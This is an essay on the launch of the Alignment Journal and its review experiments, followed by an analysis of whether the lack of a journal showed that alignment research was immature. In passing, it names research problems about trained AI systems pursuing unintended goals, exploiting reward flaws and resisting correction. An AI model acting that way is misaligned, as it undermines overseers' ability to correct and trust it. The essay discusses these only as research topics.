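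The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers called the delay silly and thought two months should be the maximum. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and editing was a burden because it was nobody's main job. Their biggest worry had been that too few people would submit, but enough did, and the organisers were happy with the quality of the papers.

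The proceedings changed a good deal for the second issue, which accompanied the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. Reviewers could earn about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it favoured the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short guide to help people decide whether to read the paper. Anyone could submit an unsolicited review and be eligible for payment. The proceedings remained non-archival, so authors could still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference.

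According to the Alignment Journal, the second issue cost about $850 per paper, which covered two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. Reviewers and authors quarrelled very little over the abstracts, although the organisers had expected them to. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slower, perhaps because payment depended on the report and not on the later discussion, or because the conference deadline had passed.

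The experiment provides little evidence that paying reviewers works, because it had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers. When the organisers described it in April 2026, they also had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

Some authors benefited before their papers were reviewed. One contributor recalled in *Research Reflections* that writing a paper for ILIAD had unexpectedly brought several separate ideas together. Some of a colleague's mathematics, which the contributor had previously admired from a distance, suddenly seemed urgent. A forum post might have had the same effect, but having to write a formal paper evidently helped.

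### Why a journal and not another conference

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, lead the new Alignment Journal as managing editors. The journal's founders said in their first announcement that they wanted work that deserved a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but was unlikely to get into a machine learning conference, for example because it didn't improve a score on a standard benchmark.

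They knew that conferences dominate machine learning and gave four reasons in the Alignment Journal's plan for choosing a journal anyway:

1. They wanted to publish papers continuously. A yearly deadline matters less when a topic has many conferences, since an author can try the next one, but alignment did not have a good home at any.
2. Organising a meeting would take a lot of work and distract from reviewing, which was their main purpose. They could add a conference later.
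3. A conference gets easy access to reviewers because its authors can review one another. The journal wanted many of its reviewers to come from other disciplines, so this would help it less.
4. Deadlines motivate people but also make reviews sloppy. The editors hoped to motivate reviewers with money and authors with deadlines for awards.

The third reason reflects a problem with the first ILIAD proceedings, where authors reviewed one another's papers and often lacked the expertise to do so. The second reason is the most questionable. Judging by past journals, a linked conference is the most effective way to bring authors to a new journal. ILIAD is an obvious candidate for the Alignment Journal because both belong to the same parent organisation, but the journal launched without such a link. It relied instead on eminent editors and on papers that other venues handled badly.

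### What reviewers earn

The editors expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews. As a starting point, they proposed $100 plus $20 for every page outside the appendices, and double that for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. The table shows the calculation for a 20-page paper.

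| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The payment schedule rewards quality more than speed. An excellent review of this paper earns an extra $500. A reviewer would have to finish five weeks early to earn the same amount for speed, and the deadline is only four weeks. If a careful review takes 12 hours, the standard payment comes to $50 an hour. Many researchers at AI companies earn more than that, so for them the payment is probably more a sign that someone values the work than a reason to do it.

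The Alignment Journal's editors thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable. Three standard reviews at $600 each and one abstract would cost $2,100, while three excellent reviews, each two weeks early, and an abstract would cost $3,900. JMLR, by Shieber's estimate, spent less than $10 per article because it did not pay its reviewers. The editors preferred to compare their figure with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, including salaries. Reviewing would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost.

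They listed several ways in which payment could go wrong:

- People who review out of goodwill may do less once it becomes a paid job.
- Editors decide which reviews are excellent, so they could favour friends, and reviewers could resent their judgement.
- Other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Some reviewers can't accept payment at all, including many government employees and foreign students on visas in the United States. The journal planned to let them direct the money to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

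Paying reviewers by the page also gives an editor on a tight budget a reason to prefer short papers. The editors accepted this because long papers take more work to review. They promised to treat the scheme as an experiment and drop it if it did harm. To judge that properly, they would need to compare paid and unpaid reviews, which will be hard with few papers.

### Reviewer abstracts and semi-confidential review

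Most journals tell readers only that a paper was accepted. The reviewers may have spent days working out which assumptions are doubtful and who would find the paper useful, but readers never learn what they concluded. Public reviews like TMLR's include this, but the alignment journal's editors thought that they made reviewers less honest and authors more defensive, and that readers had to dig through disagreements that reviewers and authors later settled.

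The reviewer abstract is meant to solve both problems. The ODYSSEY instructions ask reviewers to write 150 to 500 words, describing specific weaknesses and avoiding an overall verdict. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper on when a decision-making program would trust its own future choices. He explained the two main theorems, then warned that they rested on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Another reviewer described a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results, which few authors would write in their own abstract.

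Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but if they can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change it, their only option is to withdraw the paper. This gives the editor a strong reason to find a compromise, and could tempt reviewers to tone down their criticism.

The rest of the review is what the editors call semi-confidential:

1. Reviewers know who wrote the paper, since the editors think preprints and AI have made it hopeless to hide an author's identity. The author does not know who the reviewers are.
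2. Authors, reviewers and the editor discuss the paper in private, in something like a moderated forum thread. Reviewers can ask a question before writing a full report, so that they don't waste pages on a misunderstanding.
3. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewer abstract and normally names the reviewers, who can also sign the abstract.
4. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous. The authors may publish the discussion if they think it was unfair, and reviewers may publish their own comments.

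A reviewer thus risks some reputation by recommending a bad paper but none by getting a good one rejected. The editors acknowledged this weakness, which traditional journals share. Authors can at least respond by publishing the discussion, but many may not want to draw attention to a rejection.

The journal lists papers on its website once they have passed the editor's first check, and anyone can volunteer to review them. This borrows the Forum's main strength, that people comment on what interests them, but the editor decides who is qualified. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal, also lists papers under review and invites reports. A disadvantage is that anyone can work out which papers the journal has rejected or their authors have withdrawn.

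### Archival status

The ILIAD proceedings let authors publish their papers again elsewhere, but the Alignment Journal does not. In their plan, the editors gave arguments for and against this policy. Archival publications get more respect, and readers looking for a good paper will find it under the journal's name. But authors wary of a new journal must give up publishing the paper at a conference, and they can't use the journal only for its reviews.

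The Alignment Journal follows JMLR in making an exception for extended conference papers only if they add new theoretical results, entirely new applications or significant new insights. Adding proofs that the conference paper left out for lack of space is not enough. According to one of Fortnow's readers, the same rule kept machine learning researchers from writing journal versions. It is an odd rule for a journal that specialises in theory and wants to check proofs carefully, because the omitted proofs may be the ones no reviewer has read.

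Authors must also post a preprint, under their own names, on the arXiv or one of four similar servers. The editors make exceptions for papers the appropriate server won't take, which could help with surveys and position papers, because the arXiv tightened its rules for them in 2025. The journal charges neither authors nor readers. The editors planned to publish articles as web pages as well as PDFs, but without the interactive diagrams that took *Distill*'s authors so long to make.

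### AI in the review process

The Alignment Journal's editors decided not to ban authors or reviewers from using language models, because they could not enforce a ban and thought it wiser to adapt. In a later post, the journal's team described three tools they wanted to build or buy.

One tool would check new submissions for mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. At first only the editor would see the results. If the tool proved accurate, it could send a paper straight back to its authors, who would have to confirm that they had considered the criticism before resubmitting. This would save reviewers time but make more work for authors, so false alarms would be a serious problem.

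A second tool would suggest reviewers. In a survey the team cited, 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. A language model may suggest a statistician who works on a relevant problem but has never cited an alignment paper, and an editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

The third would be a detailed AI report on each paper, from a specialist service charging about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it didn't steer them all towards the same points.

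A much larger experiment had already produced some evidence on AI reports. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest gaps in finding technical errors, raising new points and suggesting better presentation. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that people would notice. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews were weakest at judging whether a paper was new and important.

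In 2025, ICLR had used a program to scan more than 20,000 reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and criticisms the paper had already addressed, then privately suggest changes to the reviewers. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people preferred the new version 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal's team hoped to try this too, and the journal had so few papers that its editors could check the suggestions first.

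These results suggest that AI can take over much of the error-checking while people judge importance. But models have improved considerably since both experiments, so that division of labour may not last. The team also pointed to *Mirror*, an interpretability journal in which language models do all the research and writing.

### Scope and standards

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced a scope narrower than its name suggests. It invites papers on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, especially ideas that might apply to future superintelligent ones. A paper's main claim should be one that "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Examples include a theorem, a method of supervision with a proven guarantee, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes experiments that test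 such claims and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

The editors particularly want negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published papers and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. They are currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, AI governance or computer security.

A paper has to meet three criteria:

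- **Correctness.** Its proofs, methods and arguments must be sound, and it must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. Results that are hard to reproduce count for less.
- **Insight.** It must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough, but a paper need not be new in the strict sense, so a good synthesis can qualify.
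- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be "the most valuable thing to read now".

The third criterion is much more demanding than anything TMLR requires. If a paper is only correct and potentially useful, the Alignment Journal's editors redirect it to the arXiv or a journal like TMLR. The criterion brings back the judgement of importance that NeurIPS's two committees often disagreed about. Better-matched reviewers may disagree less, but those who work on different approaches to alignment could easily differ over what is most worth reading.

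Editors turn away papers that plainly fail these criteria without sending them to reviewers. The announcement lists the common cases:

- interpretability papers that describe a model's inner workings but don't formally state what such observations can prove
- tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- unprincipled training techniques that authors evaluate mainly by performance
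- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

A large share of the safety research at machine learning conferences would fall into one of these groups. The journal therefore competes with the conferences for relatively few papers, so authors can try it more easily, but most empirical alignment researchers still publish where they did before.

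### Editors, funders and critics

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, usually recruiting an action editor to handle each paper. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI; the mathematician Daniel Murfet; the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London; and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. Seven senior researchers advise them but don't normally handle papers. These advisers include Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on safety at OpenAI. An adviser can also act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

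The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller grant, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributed in kind. The journal is legally part of a nonprofit called Principles of Intelligence and is expected to become independent.

One reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make tests of their models' capabilities more prestigious. The reply was that company funding would bring more risk of bias than it was worth, although the journal might consider personal donations from a company's current or former employees. Bias could also come from the journal's editors and advisers, some of whom work for those companies. As of April 2026, the journal had not settled its policy on conflicts of interest.

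Another reader of the Alignment Journal's plan feared a flood of worthless AI-written submissions and wanted a filter from the start. The editors replied that they expected to reject such papers by hand at first, so that reviewers would not have to read most of them. They did not know how soon they would need automatic tools. The journal's narrow scope may help, but a language model can produce a plausible theorem, and a false proof takes longer to reject than a bad survey.

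Others questioned the scope. One thought the journal's real subject was theoretical AI safety, much of which isn't about giving AI the right values. Another, who thought the most important questions in alignment were philosophical, asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy. The managing editors answered that they could review only fields in which they had a good editor, and that a new mathematical journal could hurt its reputation if it seemed to lack rigor. But they also saw no point in a journal that excluded the most important work. As a compromise, the September scope lists moral philosophy as a welcome topic but requires conceptual arguments to be precise.

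### The journal in December 2026

The managing editors originally hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began inviting selected authors in September and opened to everyone on October 22, in line with a later plan to open that month.

The journal had apparently not published any papers by early December. That isn't surprising after six weeks, since reviewers alone nominally have four weeks to report. The editors eventually aim to publish papers about a month after submission, but they warned that they would be slower at first. Even TMLR, with a much larger pool of reviewers, typically took about three months to reach a decision in 2024.

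The Alignment Journal's editors have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. In the first announcement, its founders said the journal would continue only if researchers gave positive feedback and the editorial board still believed it was doing some good. If it closes, they intend to keep its accepted papers online.

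## Does the lack of a journal show that a field is immature?

One of the Alignment Forum's founders called alignment "quite preparadigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes a paradigm as an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that shows a community of researchers which problems and methods are legitimate. Researchers who share a paradigm can stop arguing about fundamentals and study narrow problems in depth, which Kuhn called a sign of maturity. He wrote that when researchers founded specialised journals and societies, and claimed a place for their subject in university teaching, this had usually accompanied the group's "first reception of a single paradigm" (p. 19).

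Alignment had no journal before 2026. It may also have lacked a paradigm, but the absence of a journal is weak evidence for that.

### What Kuhn claimed

Kuhn was describing what had usually happened, not proposing a test of maturity. In his account, a field acquires a paradigm before it acquires journals. His main example is electricity, which had almost as many theories as important experimenters in the early eighteenth century. Some treated attraction as fundamental, some gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought electricity was a fluid. Several of the last group tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then won over most of the field. By 1780 this agreement let electrical researchers take their foundations for granted, so they increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books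 for the educated public.

In the same passage, Kuhn excluded medicine, technology and law because those fields exist mainly to meet an external need. Alignment research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, arguably belongs in that group, as does much of computer science.

He also thought the pattern had held only from the early nineteenth century until shortly before he wrote, when journals and societies "acquired a prestige of their own". After that, researchers could found a journal to make their field look respectable. Kuhn left open whether parts of social science had any paradigm, although psychologists and sociologists had run journals since the nineteenth century.

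### Three explanations for the missing journal

The simplest explanation is that alignment was too immature to have a journal. Editors need referees who can tell good work from bad, which is hard if the referees disagree about what the field is trying to do. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls the field "still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about its core problems and the main threats. Some worry most about an AI system seizing control, others about people losing control gradually, and researchers with one agenda may see little use in another.

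Adam Shimi, who proposed a journal in 2021 in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, held a similar view of the field. When readers suggested writing a textbook instead, he replied that research on learning people's preferences and research on the theory of agents would need different opening chapters. He thought alignment had very few results settled enough for a textbook. But he still wanted a journal, so he evidently didn't think that a field had to agree on its foundations first. (One reader pointed out that psychology textbooks often present several incompatible theories of the same thing.)

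*Pre-paradigmatic*, by the research group Dovetail, gives a more careful version of the diagnosis. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them. According to Dovetail, researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining, but not on the concepts, theories or methods for making progress. Two referees could therefore agree that a paper's question is good but disagree about whether the paper has answered it.

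A second explanation is custom. Machine learning researchers post preprints and go to conferences, and alignment researchers who trained with them did the same. A commenter on Shimi's proposal defended this practice, arguing that journals were often a year or more out of date, and that a narrow one would do little for anyone's academic career and might further isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, made a related point in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He said that people have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference starts, which researchers in almost any branch of machine learning could also say.

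But custom can't explain why many alignment researchers avoided conferences too. David Krueger of the University of Montreal asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they were too busy, or that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. The last answer would be odd from people following machine learning's norms.

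Time was another concern. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences took about three months. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expected human-level AI within two years might not want to spend time writing papers. A researcher who expects this has little use for a journal, even in a mature field.

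The founders of the Alignment Journal prefer a third explanation, that existing venues left a gap because conferences served experimental work reasonably well but theory badly. There is decent evidence for the claim about experimental work. *You should go to ML conferences*, a forum post urging safety researchers to attend, counted about a third of the best paper awards at one ICML as relevant to safety or alignment.

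Shimi gave two examples of influential work that was hard to find a venue for, neither of which would improve a benchmark score. *Risks from Learned Optimization* analysed how a trained system could pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. *Logical Induction* covered how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

But the gap may have been too small to support a journal. Another commenter on Shimi's proposal guessed that in 2021 only about two great papers a year failed to get into the top AI venues, and wanted more than 20 before anyone started a journal. That guess depends heavily on what counts as great. Still, experimentalists had somewhere to publish and theorists were few, so the gap could have been real and gone unfilled for years.

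A shortage of suitable reviewers is hard to separate from immaturity as an explanation, because the work that lacked a venue was mostly work that lacked agreed concepts. If the shortage were the only problem, well-chosen referees should judge alignment theory fairly consistently, whereas in an immature field even they would often disagree about what a paper has achieved.

Another comment on the proposal suggests that the gap might never have closed by itself. Researchers motivated by existential risk often chose a subject because it was important and academics were neglecting it, and they and their funders tended to move on once it became respectable. A journal that waited for alignment theory to gain academic standing could have arrived after many of its intended authors had left.

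### How much a missing journal should change one's mind

Suppose someone is unsure whether alignment was mature before 2026 and then learns that it had no journal. Bayes' rule says how far this should move them:

odds of immaturity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of no journal if immature ÷ chance of no journal if mature)

How strongly the lack of a journal suggests that a field is immature depends on how much more often immature fields lack journals than mature fields do. The table uses invented rates and starts from even odds that the field is immature.

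| Type of field | No journal if immature | No journal if mature | Ratio | Chance of immaturity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning subfield | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Specialty in a journal-based science | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

With the machine learning rates, the lack of a journal raises the probability that a field is immature only from 50% to 53%. The same fact about a specialty in a journal-based science would be strong evidence of immaturity. A biologist and a machine learning researcher could therefore react very differently to learning that alignment had no journal, and both could be reasoning correctly from what they know of their own fields.

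Alignment also drew people from mathematics and philosophy, so suppose we are only 80% sure that machine learning is the right comparison. The chance that a mature field would have no journal is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. The ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.4, which raises the probability of immaturity to 58%. The missing journal would be strong evidence only if we were fairly confident that alignment was more like biology than like machine learning.

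It would be hard to measure how often mature and immature subfields actually lack journals, because someone would first have to judge each subfield's maturity without considering whether it had a journal. Size would also complicate the comparison, since a field of 50 to 100 people, as alignment was in 2018, may lack a journal because it has too few authors and referees.

If 20% of mature machine learning subfields have a journal and only 10% of immature ones do, then finding that a subfield has a journal doubles the odds that it is mature, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. The Alignment Journal's launch would then be stronger evidence that the field is mature than the lack of a journal was that it was immature. But this result is sensitive to the rate for immature subfields. If 15% of them have journals, the probability rises only to 57%.

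### Fields with and without journals

Whether a field has its own journal seems to depend more on the parent discipline's habits than on the field's maturity. Researchers in fairness, causal learning and graph learning built productive communities around conferences without founding journals. Interpretability had a journal, *Distill*, from 2017 to 2021, and lost it while the subject was still growing. The field was probably not more mature in 2018, when it had a journal but far fewer results, than it was after *Distill* closed.

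A field can also start a journal very early. Langley launched *Machine Learning* in 1986 while admitting that its subject was hard to define. Researchers trying to build machines with the broad abilities of people had the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, even though many other AI researchers doubted that the goal made sense.

That journal published some safety research, but this didn't persuade alignment researchers that they needed a journal too. One commenter on Shimi's proposal had heard safety researchers say that a paper published there was probably not worth reading. Others apparently treated it as a last resort for work that no "real conference" would take. This is hearsay and may be unfair. But if readers think this way, they won't take publication in a journal as a sign of quality, even if the journal has existed for years.

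The commenter who wanted more than 20 excluded papers a year also worried that a journal with little prestige could do harm. Even the *Journal of Causal Inference*, associated with the eminent computer scientist Judea Pearl, had attracted criticism on Twitter, and the commenter considered causal inference somewhat more advanced than alignment. On this view, alignment researchers could have had good reasons to delay founding a journal, whether or not they were able to referee one another's work.

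Philosophy of AI is a closer comparison because its questions overlap with alignment's. The field has its own journal, *Philosophy of AI*, which publishes articles on a rolling basis. Its editors announced four articles in July (Löhr and Müller, 2026, *New articles published!*).

Philosophers of AI are no closer to agreeing on fundamentals than alignment researchers are. In the same journal, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to critics of an earlier paper in which they questioned whether alignment could work at all. One challenge they raised was that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Kuhn would not expect members of a mature field to argue about whether its central aim is achievable.

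So both fields were young, had overlapping questions and lacked a paradigm, but only philosophy of AI, whose parent discipline publishes in journals, had a journal. Of these comparisons, this is the best evidence that custom explains which fields have journals. But it is only one pair, and philosophy of AI could recruit referees from a much older discipline whose members were used to reviewing for journals.

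Experimental philosophy also weakens the second row of the table. Researchers in this field, who use surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions, have been active since the early 2000s, but the first issue of the journal Experimental Philosophy came out only in 2026. In an article in that issue, Paul Rehren asks whether the field has lost momentum.

A specialty in a journal-based discipline can evidently go two decades without its own journal, because general journals will publish its papers. The 10% in the table is therefore probably too low for small specialties. If the figure were 40%, the ratio would fall from 9 to 2.25, and the lack of a journal would be only moderate evidence of immaturity, even in philosophy.

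### What the 2026 launch adds

The Alignment Journal opened while people were still arguing about its scope and whether "alignment" was the right word for it. Its editorial policies also suggest a field without a paradigm. The editors especially welcome work that connects alignment with any of ten areas, from information theory and statistical physics to moral philosophy. Their criterion of value is demanding, but it has to hold for only some alignment researchers. This is sensible for a divided field because the editors can accept a paper without everyone agreeing on what matters.

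All of this supports the view that alignment is immature, but it also counts against the idea that immaturity had prevented a journal. Alignment researchers did not unite around anything comparable to Franklin's theory between Shimi's proposal in 2021 and the launch in 2026. They still managed to start a journal, so the lack of a paradigm can't have made a journal impossible before.

Other things had changed. The commenter who advised waiting in 2021 set four rough conditions for a journal:

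- Safety researchers should be publishing three to ten times as many papers a year as the field of causal inference was then.
- About six sympathetic professors, all tenured or highly cited, should want to be editors.
- More than 20 great papers a year should be failing to get into other top venues.
- There should be at least a 20% chance that somebody else would start a worse journal within three years.

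These conditions concern the field's size, its standing, and competition, and none of them requires researchers to agree on concepts or methods. By 2026 the journal had recruited enough senior academics to meet, or nearly meet, the condition about editors. The commenter had expected the case for a journal to become stronger within one and a half to three years, but more than five years passed before one opened.

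The launch went against machine learning's custom, and several of the people responsible, such as Riedel in physics and Murfet in algebraic geometry, had come from disciplines with different customs. This fits the idea that researchers publish the way they learned to in their own discipline, though Hadfield-Menell and other editors come from computer science. The launch also shows that a small group with funding could overcome the custom.

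The journal's focus on theory matches its founders' claim about a gap, but this is weak evidence that the gap exists, because the founders wrote both the claim and the scope. Submissions will be better evidence. If most are good papers that conferences would have rejected or reviewed badly, the founders were right about the gap. If too few such papers arrive, the guess of two great papers a year may have been close.

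A journal can also change the field it serves. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts any recognisably cohesive community of researchers as a discipline, and says AI safety is clearly one. It adds that once journals, conferences and funding bodies formalise a discipline's boundaries, those boundaries have more effect, including on whom the public treats as an expert. If the Alignment Journal's editors apply the same standards for long enough, authors may start writing to them. Alignment could then become more unified because it has a journal, the reverse of the order Kuhn described.

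### Better measures of maturity

Reviewer agreement would be a more direct measure of whether alignment researchers share standards than the lack of a journal. It can be scored with kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In the 2014 NIPS experiment, the two committees agreed on 74% of papers, and chance alone would have produced 61%, so kappa was (74 − 61) ÷ (100 − 61), or about 0.33. That is a low score even though machine learning has plenty of shared methods, so a low score in alignment would not be enough to call the field immature.

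*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for scoring eight alignment papers against a checklist of good research practice. The two figures aren't comparable, because it is much easier to agree on whether a paper follows a listed practice than on whether it deserves to be published. A useful test would be to send the same alignment papers to two sets of referees and have them judge soundness and importance separately. Researchers who share a paradigm should mostly agree about soundness, even if they disagree about importance.

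Another sign of a field's maturity is whether researchers check one another's results. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share could still be as high as 28%. One person classified the papers, and there was no comparison group from another field. All ten came from areas such as interpretability and training with human feedback, so we can learn little from them about theory, where checking a result usually means reading a proof. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations properly, so the lack of checks was not due to authors being unaware of what could be wrong.

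Shared problems are easier to find. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems, including how to supervise systems whose work is hard to check and how to stop them exploiting flaws in their reward. But *Mind the Gap!* also describes subfields that use the same terms with different motives and scope, so a common list of problems can hide a lot of disagreement.

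*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts how many research agendas address each problem on a list that one researcher drew up in 2023. For example, 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. Repeating the count every year would show whether researchers were converging on the same problems, but not whether they were making progress together, since many groups can work on one problem without using each other's results.

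In machine learning, shared problems usually take the form of benchmarks, and Navaie argues that benchmarks suit alignment badly. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests gets an excellent score, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%. If so, alignment could mature without the leaderboards that other machine learning subfields rely on, and anyone who judged maturity by benchmarks would miss it.

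In Kuhn's account, a scientist with a paradigm starts where the textbook stops and doesn't have to justify every concept again. Dovetail, by contrast, describes many of its research problems as finding definitions. Citations could show whether alignment work accumulates. One could sample alignment papers and count how many use an earlier alignment result as a premise, not just as background, and how often that result comes from a different research agenda.

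According to Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Anyone counting citations would therefore also have to look for earlier work that papers fail to cite. They should also separate citations within a research group from those between groups, since alignment researchers often work closely together and may cite a colleague's result that nobody else has found useful.
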